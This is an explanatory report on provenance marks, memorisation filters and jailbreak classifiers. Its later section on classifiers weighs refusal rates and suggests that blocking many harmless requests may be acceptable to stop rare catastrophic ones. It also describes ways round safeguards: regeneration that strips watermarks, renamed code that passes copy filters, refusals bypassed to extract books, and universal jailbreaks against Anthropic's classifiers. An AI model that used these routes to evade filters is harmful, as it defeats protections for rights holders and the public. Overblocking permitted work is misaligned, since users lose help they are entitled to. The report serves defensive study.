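The researchers then marked product photographs with TrustMark, altered them in 35 ways and tried both routes on every copy.

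| Method | Share of altered copies traced to the original |
|---|---|
| TrustMark watermark | 62% |
| DINOv2-S fingerprint | 61% |
| Both methods | 55% |
| At least one of the two | 69% |

The watermark was more robust to noise and added text, and the fingerprint to padding and slight rotation. Both failed when the picture was heavily cropped, rotated by 15 degrees or more, or shown as part of a larger screenshot. If a reader's screenshot of the flooded street includes the caption and buttons around it, these tools will probably not recover the picture's record. A screenshot trimmed to the picture alone is closer to ordinary resizing and compression, which both methods usually survived.

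The 69 percent figure gives a severe crop the same weight as light compression, which is surely more common, so it is not an estimate for real social media posts. It also does not apply to SynthID, because the benchmark covered only openly available models. The three researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, but they state that it developed none of the methods they tested.

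Adding a watermark can also change an image's fingerprint enough to prevent a match. Watermarking moved one fingerprint, the ISCC Image-Code, beyond its matching threshold for 62 percent of images. A provider that uses both should therefore watermark the image first and then register the fingerprint of the watermarked version.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

A watermark that survives everyday edits may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that regenerating a picture with another model can remove invisible watermarks from its pixels. Regeneration produces a picture that looks much like the original but has new pixels. Bistroń and Piotrowski add that this threat grows as generative models improve, even if attackers put in no more effort.

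Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. SynthID's encoder and decoder are proprietary, and the developers aim to make attacks by outsiders impractical on a large scale. Publishing the decoder would let anyone check pictures independently, but it would also make the watermark much easier to remove.

A forged mark can discredit a genuine photograph or text. Forgers can also target a registry of images. In tests with 100 images per setting, small changes to an unrelated picture made it the top match for a chosen registered image in 87 percent of attempts against one fingerprint and 60 percent against another. The attack succeeded in at most 6 percent of attempts against two simpler fingerprints, even with larger changes.

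In such a case the manifest's signature is valid, but the manifest belongs to a different picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a match should only point to a possible record, which someone must confirm. Gowal and colleagues suggest counting a picture as Google's only if it has the right payload and also resembles an entry in a database of generated images. A forger would then have to defeat both checks, but Google would have to store a description of each picture, at least for a limited time.

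### Who adds marks and who can check them

OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for its image generator DALL-E 3 but, according to Gowal and colleagues, had not released one by 2025. In May 2026 it adopted Google's SynthID, so the two companies' images can now carry the same type of watermark, whereas in text every provider needs its own detector.

Google at first restricted its verification service to trusted testers, then opened a public detector in October 2026. SynthID's payload can distinguish between companies that share the system, so a single detector could in principle cover images from both Google and OpenAI. It could not read the watermarks that Meta and Microsoft developed.

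Public access to a watermark detector helps people check a suspicious image, but it also lets attackers test whether they have removed the mark. Limiting the number of queries slows attackers down, but it also restricts newsrooms and researchers who need to check large collections.

Content Credentials are more open in this respect, because anyone with suitable software can verify a signature without asking the company that made the picture, provided the manifest reaches them. Meta has announced that it will follow the C2PA standard and show the information to users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. To label a picture this way, these platforms must check the manifest when the file is uploaded, because it may be gone by the time the picture reaches a reader.

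### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a method or a minimum detection rate.

The Code of Practice of June 2026 calls for two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark, for most content, but only one for free-form text. The code is voluntary, and Meta and Microsoft have signed it, but the duty in the Act also applies to companies that have not signed.

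Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that an amending law gave older systems until 2 December 2026. Article 99 of the Act allows fines for a breach of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50(2) applies to the providers of generative systems and does not by itself require social networks to preserve the marks or show them to readers. In the example, OpenAI could comply fully and the image of the flooded street could still appear without a label. Because the marks must be robust, providers have a reason to add a watermark, since uploading an image would often remove its metadata.

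### What a missing mark means

Because neither kind of mark blocks anything, a marked picture causes the same harm as an unmarked one if nobody checks it.

The absence of a mark does not prove where a picture came from. The flooded street might be a real photograph, a generated picture that has lost its marks, or the output of a generator that never added any. SynthID-Image is a separate program that runs after the generator, and its developers see the ease of turning it off as an advantage. Users of an open-weight model could skip such a step, as they can with a text watermark. The Stable Signature method instead trains part of the generator to put a watermark in every picture, but users can change the weights of that part too.

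The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a picture was not generated. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fifth of the pictures on a network are generated, half of those come from systems that add marks, and the marks remain detectable in 70 percent of copies. A detector will then find a mark in only 35 percent of the generated pictures. If it finds none, the probability that a picture is generated falls from 20 to about 14 percent. If it finds one, the probability rises to almost 99 percent, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

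Labels could mislead people, because a reader used to seeing them on generated pictures may take an unlabelled one for a photograph. As more companies add marks, this assumption will seem more reasonable, and a generator that doesn't add them will be more useful to someone who wants to deceive.

Gowal and colleagues write that the SynthID-Image watermark alone will not end misinformation or impersonation, and that it has to work alongside C2PA and other tools that all the major companies adopt. They argue for marking images because platforms can check every upload automatically, without relying on readers to become suspicious. Watermarks and metadata also fail in different circumstances, so a watermark may remain after the metadata is gone.

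Most people who share a generated picture probably don't try to hide its origin. If the person who posted the picture of the flooded street didn't alter the file, the network could read the credential on upload and label the picture before anyone saw it. An investigator who received only a compressed copy could still look for the watermark and, if it was there, ask the company that made the picture to check its records.

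## Checking outputs against the training text: OLMoTrace, MemFree and GitHub Copilot

A watermark can show which system produced a text, but not whether the text repeats the model's training data. Software can check for that by looking up the output in that data. If it finds a match, it can show the user the source, which is a form of provenance tracking, or withhold the passage, which is a form of output filtering.

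Checking outputs against the training text is useful because language models memorise some of that text and can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. It may include song lyrics, chapters of novels, licensed code or somebody's phone number.

### How OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens

The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data. Its tool OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that also appear in that data and links them to the documents. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

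1. The software finds every run of tokens in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data, and drops any run that is part of a longer match. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To score a run, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens, so long runs and rare words get the lowest scores.
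3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, as well as extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and the answer as a whole.

Reading through all the data for every answer would take too long, so the institute built a sorted index in advance. The index lists every position in the data, in dictionary order of the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the software repeatedly halves the list until it finds where the phrase would belong, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. The longest match must start at one of the two entries next to that place, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with a missing word are next to where it would appear.

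In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens. The test ran on a single server with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo connects Seattle's Space Needle with the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can open the original web page and decide whether to trust it. In another example, the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matches text in hobbit fan fiction.

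Any developer could offer this service, but outsiders can't build it for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because they don't have the training data.

### Why a match does not explain an answer

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Suppose a thousand web pages contain the same sentence about the Space Needle. OLMoTrace might display one of them, even though deleting that page before training would probably not have changed the answer. The model could also have learned the fact from a page that words it differently, which an exact search would miss.

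Training-data attribution is the causal question of how the answer would change if a particular document had been absent from the training data. One classical approach, influence functions, estimates what would happen if a training example had counted for slightly more or less in training. It uses the gradients for that example and for the answer, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight. It can therefore identify a paraphrase as an influence, or a document that shares no phrase with the answer.

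Influence functions work on a small scale, but Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens because they require too much computation. OLMoTrace instead relies on the assumption that training documents with the same wording as an output are likely to have influenced it.

Exact search has particular trouble with code, because programmers can rename variables freely. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name cuts a long match into short pieces, which also occur in many unrelated programs.

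### MemFree: blocking the token that completes a match

A filter can run the same kind of search while the model is writing. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one called MemFree decoding to test how much protection a nearly perfect block on exact copying would give. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it form a sequence from the training data. If they do, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The answer then continues with different wording, whereas a filter on the finished output would have to reject the whole text.

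Storing the training data next to the model would be impractical, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that are all 0 at first. Each listed sequence switches a few of them to 1, at positions that a hash function determines. To check a new sequence, the software looks at its positions and reports a match if all of them are 1. It never misses a listed sequence, but it sometimes reports one that isn't on the list because other entries happen to have switched on the same bits. The number of bits needed per sequence depends only on the accepted error rate f:

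bits per sequence = −ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At an error rate of 1 percent, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per sequence, whatever the sequence's length. Ippolito and colleagues included only ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Their filter for the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes, was 1.6 gigabytes, compared with the 40.5 gigabytes required to include every sequence.

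Without MemFree, the largest model in the test, a six-billion-weight version of GPT-Neo, reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word. With MemFree it reproduced four, all of them too rare in the training data to be on the filter's list.

MemFree also blocks acceptable text. In a dataset of summarized US bills, 88.6 percent of the human-written reference summaries contained at least one sequence that the filter would have stopped a model from writing. Some of these matches were Bloom filter errors, but others were the names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

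In one Russian test set, the filter matched 42.9 percent of all ten-token sequences, compared with 3.0 percent in the bill summaries. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. Requiring a longer match would spare more names and common phrases but also let longer copies through.

### Near copies

In an invented example, a training set contains the line of code `total = price * quantity + shipping`, which has seven tokens, and a filter blocks any five consecutive tokens from that line. The model's vocabulary, like many, has separate tokens for an equals sign with and without a space in front.

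| Output | Exact check | Check that ignores spaces |
|---|---|---|
| `total = price * quantity + shipping` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `total=price*quantity+shipping` | Passes | Blocked |
| `total = cost * quantity + shipping` | Passes | Passes |

All three lines do the same calculation. The last one changes only a name, but that name is the third of seven tokens, so every run of five tokens includes it. No run matches, and the line passes the filter.

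Models produce such near copies without being prompted to. When MemFree blocks a token, the model often produces a synonym, a misspelling or different punctuation and then returns to the original wording. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. With MemFree, the score stayed at about 0.6 for every model size. The researchers counted anything above 0.75 as memorised, but also found clear copying in some texts below that threshold.

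Near copies are common even when no filter blocks exact ones. When Ippolito and colleagues counted both kinds, they found up to twice as many memorised passages as a check for exact copies alone would have found.

The 0.75 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers caution that a filter based on it might block too much. Judging whether two passages say the same thing in different words requires classifiers that assess meaning, and these also make errors.

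### GitHub Copilot's choice between blocking and referencing

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers both uses of the lookup. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that June, to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. GitHub's current documentation still gives a length of about 150 characters, counting the suggestion and the code around it. Copilot compares this text with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Depending on a setting, it either discards a matching suggestion or allows it with a code reference, which links to the files containing the same code and names any licence Copilot finds. A programmer can then credit the source or remove the code.

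GitHub says typically less than 1 percent of suggestions match. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. When Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, it looks for references only after the programmer accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered.

Copilot searches public code instead of its models' training data, so a match doesn't show that the model was trained on the file. A programmer may still need to know about the match, because the licence applies regardless of where the model learned the code.

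Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's blocking option in 2022. It stopped an exact copy of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but Copilot could still produce the function with other variable names. In other cases, copied text passed the filter when it had small errors or changes in capitalization or spacing. GitHub said the filter ignored spaces, but the researchers suspected that it treated tabs differently. They informed GitHub and OpenAI before publishing, and GitHub may have changed the filter since, but how it works is not public.

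Copilot's coding agent, which works on longer tasks in the background, cannot block matching code. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent will still use matching code when an organisation has chosen to block it, and will highlight it in the session log. The organisation then depends on someone reading the log to find the matches.

### Books recovered from deployed chatbots

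*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It measured how much of a book each model would reproduce, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches. The table gives the best result for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past refusals? |
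|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by overall risk. Although they mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised unusually well, most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less.

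All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. But when Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December 2025, three months after notifying the companies, their approach still worked on some of the systems.

Exact checks miss near copies that contain no long matching runs. That probably doesn't explain these results, since most of a novel in nearly its original wording should contain many runs of ten identical tokens. A filter like MemFree with the book on its list would have interfered constantly. More likely, the systems had no such filter for these books, or set its match length too high.

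### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a standard that doesn't depend on matching strings, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Near access-freeness therefore compares a model with one that never had access:

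p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and "safe" is a model trained without the protected work. The inequality has to hold for every output and every protected work. If k is 0, the model is no more likely than the safe model to produce any given output. Raising k by 1 doubles the maximum permitted probability.

Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of one in four. Its chance of writing the whole passage by coincidence is 2^−200. With k at 20, the other model's chance is at most 2^−180, which is effectively zero. For a ten-token phrase, however, the safe model's chance is 2^−20, so the upper limit on the other model's chance is 1 and the standard doesn't restrict it from producing the phrase.

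The standard handles near copies better than a lookup does. If you sum the inequality over every version of a passage with changed names or spacing, the same limit applies to all of them together. So if the safe model is very unlikely to write any of these versions, the other model is too.

One way to meet the standard is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and to train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two probabilities, divided by their sum Z so that the total is 1:

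p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z

One of the two models, q₁ or q₂, has never had access to the work and serves as the safe model. The combined model gives any output at most 1/Z times the probability that the safe model gives it, so k is log₂(1/Z). For example, q₁ might have memorised a lyric and give it a probability of 90 percent, while q₂ gives it one in a billion. If the two models agree on the relative chances of all other answers, Z is about 0.1 and k is about 3.3. The combined model would then produce the lyric about once in 100 million attempts.

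This guarantee requires the developer to train two models, each on only half the data. It fails if copies of the work are in both halves, which is hard to rule out for a popular song that many websites quote.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* leaves open how large k may be and which model counts as safe. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection by proving that a model can meet the standard and still enable verbatim copying. The limit applies only to a single prompt written independently of the training data. With 50 prompts and k set to 20 for each, the combined factor could reach 2^1000, which allows practically any output. Even a single prompt can defeat the guarantee if it draws on a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

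The standard also cannot identify lawful copying. A parody or a book review may quote a passage legally, and a low k would prevent that too.

### Stored lyrics in a Munich court

Courts have begun to decide whether text memorised by a model counts as a copy even before a user prompts the model for it. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for German composers and lyricists. The case concerned nine songs in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple questions, such as a request for a song's chorus, produced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. Some answers included invented lines, but the court still considered the songs recognisable.

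*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found reproduction both in the text shown to the user and in the memorised text in the model itself. An exception in EU law for text and data mining allowed OpenAI to copy works while compiling the training data, but in the court's view it did not cover the training itself. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. OpenAI argued that outputs depend on users' prompts, but the court held the company responsible because it controls how the system works.

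If this reasoning stands, an output filter would solve only part of the problem, because the lyrics would remain in the weights. The court's order bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI would need a licence, a model trained without the songs, or a reliable way to remove a work's influence from the weights.

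OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the ruling misunderstands the technology because models learn statistical relationships and do not store retrievable copies, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports. The appeal was still undecided at the end of July 2026, when the same Munich chamber ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. That judgment, also open to appeal, again treated songs as reproduced in the model. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, however, a British court had found that the model did not store its training data, Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* notes.

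### American rulings and the duty to prevent copying

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) was closer to OpenAI's description. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under a US statute that prohibits removing information such as authors' names and licence terms from a copy of a work, alleging that Copilot reproduced their code without it. The court held in September that Copilot, as the programmers themselves described it, generates new works that never contained this information, so there was nothing to remove.

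The court did not require an output to be identical to the original. According to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, minor cosmetic changes would not necessarily protect a company that copied a work and removed the author's name. The judges left open whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, and the programmers' contract claims are still pending. The decision's description of a model conflicts with the Munich ruling's, but the two rulings answer different legal questions.

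Output safeguards can become a legal obligation even before a court decides whether copying is unlawful. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over lyrics that Claude reproduced. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*. After a hearing in October 2026, the court had still not decided whether training on the lyrics was fair use, an American exception to copyright. Safeguards can also affect the evidence in such cases. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two earlier US lawsuits over books found no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of the authors' works.

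The EU's Court of Justice may soon rule on what a provider must do to prevent copying. The case, Like Company v Google, concerns news articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering, not text it memorised in training. In a non-binding opinion to the court in November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar said an answer may infringe a publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses an article's wording, but not if it only reports the facts. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would hold a provider responsible if infringement is built into its business model or it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent infringement.

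Szpunar also considers training on protected works generally lawful under the text and data mining exception, unless the rights holder has opted out. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expect the judgment within months. If the court adopts Szpunar's test of recognisable wording, a filter that catches only exact copies may not be enough, because an article with a few words changed would still be recognisable.

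## Classifiers that screen outputs: Constitutional Classifiers and Claude Fable 5

A model can word instructions for making a chemical weapon in countless ways, so a filter can't reliably catch them by checking a list, as it can with a copied passage whose original is listed. The filter has to judge what a text means, and developers train classifiers to do that.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works for nearly every question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic designed to block universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter targets these because a beginner trying to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions in a row, and couldn't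 tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### From written rules to training examples

The filter starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns them into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without training in refusal writes prompts on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any accidental refusals.
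2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones, and the developers add a stock of harmless prompts from contractors.
4. The developers train two smaller or similar-sized language models on the results. One becomes the input classifier, which screens prompts, and the other the output classifier, which scores answers.

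The rules on permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions, because a classifier that had only seen examples of dangerous chemistry might learn to flag anything about chemicals. Written rules also let developers adapt the filter quickly, by adding a new threat to the list and generating examples of it instead of collecting them by hand.

### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waited for the last token would delay the answer, so Anthropic's output classifier is a streaming filter, which estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

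Each training example has only one label, y, for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues therefore penalise the classifier for its estimate at every position:

L = λ L_NTP + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the classifier from fitting the examples too closely, and λ sets its weight. By the last quarter of training, the estimate is the highest value so far:

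p_t = max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)

The function σ converts the classifier's score z_s at each position into a probability. Suppose the probabilities at five successive points in an answer are 2, 5, 40, 91 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 80 percent. The system stops at the fourth point, so the user never receives the fifth, and its lower probability makes no difference. Using the maximum in training matches this behaviour.

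A streaming filter cannot withdraw text that the user has already seen, so it has to act quickly. During testing, a programming error in the software around the classifier let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the success to this error.

### Attacks on the first version

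Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions. A tester could earn up to $15,000 for an approach that got the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer all ten. An automatic grader accepted an answer that scored at least half as many points for detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

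The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports.

An attacker who needs every step gains much less from partial success. If each question has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to illustrate the benefit, but they caution that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

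The prototype was too strict for any product because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a usable filter would have performed against the same people.

To make a more practical version, the researchers expanded the rules on permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. They also wrote a new constitution limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in an automated test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86 percent of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

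This version needed 23.7 percent more computation than the unguarded model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 user conversations. The difference was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to establish the true increase. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals rise more noticeably for chemistry questions, as one would expect from a chemical-weapons filter.

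Anthropic opened a version of the filter to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Two features of the demonstration favoured the attackers. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them after the first successful attacks.

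### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, so it could miss meaning that depends on both. "Two spoonfuls, then wait an hour" is harmless as advice about cough syrup but might be harmful in reply to another question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps scoring the answer in light of the prompt as the model writes.

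Reading everything twice with a capable classifier takes a lot of computation, and the new design needed 50 percent more than the old one. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade in which a small first classifier checks all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final system, a method that needs even less computation replaces the first classifier.

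The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Cost, with the older design at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
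| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent overhead in the last row is a share of the computation used by the older classifiers, not of the computation used to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the model's own computation. This is close to what the earlier figure implies, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent.

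Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from 0.38 percent. The comparison is generous, because the earlier figure came from a different constitution and a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073 percent of real traffic, so the final system cut refusals by about a third.

The evidence for better resistance is also weaker than it looks from the rates. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. The attempts aren't fully independent, because one person may try hundreds of variations on the same idea. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some trials.

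Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that gave as much detail as an unguarded model. But expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a filter that survives a bounty programme may still fail against better-equipped attackers.

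Theorists have shown that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a filter with less computing power than the model it screens cannot recognise everything the model can express.

### A probe on the model's activations

The cheap first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As the model writes, it computes activations at every layer anyway. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

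p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a Google model with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need around eight billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

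Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each exchange has only one label, which covers the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one then gives dangerous instructions. With ordinary training, the shared paragraph counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it about a 50 percent probability of being harmful.

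The researchers avoid this by weighting the penalty at each token:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here w_t is now the weight of token t in the penalty, z_t is the probe's score for that token, and τ is a constant set to 1. If the score is −4 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the dangerous part, a token in the dangerous part counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, however, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the probe learns to avoid such errors.

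The scores are also averages over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from setting off the filter. Each change reduced successful attacks in tests on stored jailbreak attempts, and the two together worked best. Using every layer of the model also worked better than using only a few.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

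z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In an invented example, the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2. The system combines this with the classifier's score and blocks anything with a final score above 0. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If it is −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system stops the answer.

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its visible output. But when used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, and it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

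In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it made decisions about users' requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. All these figures come from Anthropic's own researchers.

### Why most blocked exchanges can be harmless

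A filter with a refusal rate of 0.05 percent could still block mostly acceptable exchanges, because dangerous requests may be much rarer than that. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 acceptable ones, so about one in 54 blocked exchanges is harmful.

The general formula for the harmful share of what a filter blocks is

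share = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where s is the proportion of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, f is its false-positive rate, and b is the base rate, the proportion of all exchanges that are harmful. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would block 9,500 harmful and 4,995 acceptable ones, and about two-thirds of its decisions to block would be right.

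The company running the filter usually doesn't know the base rate, because it sees only the harmful exchanges it catches, so it should be slow to treat a blocked request as evidence against the user. In the first example, suspending every user whose request the filter blocked would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks far more acceptable ones. If a stricter setting caught 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would block four more harmful exchanges and nearly 495,000 more acceptable ones, or about 124,000 for each additional harmful one. A company might still accept this if a single answer could help somebody cause a catastrophe, especially if blocked users received something better than a refusal.

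### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic made such a choice on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, the first model of its class for the general public. The company had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Selected partners received Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Fable 5's filters therefore suppress abilities that remain in the weights, and Anthropic can restore those abilities for chosen customers by removing a filter.

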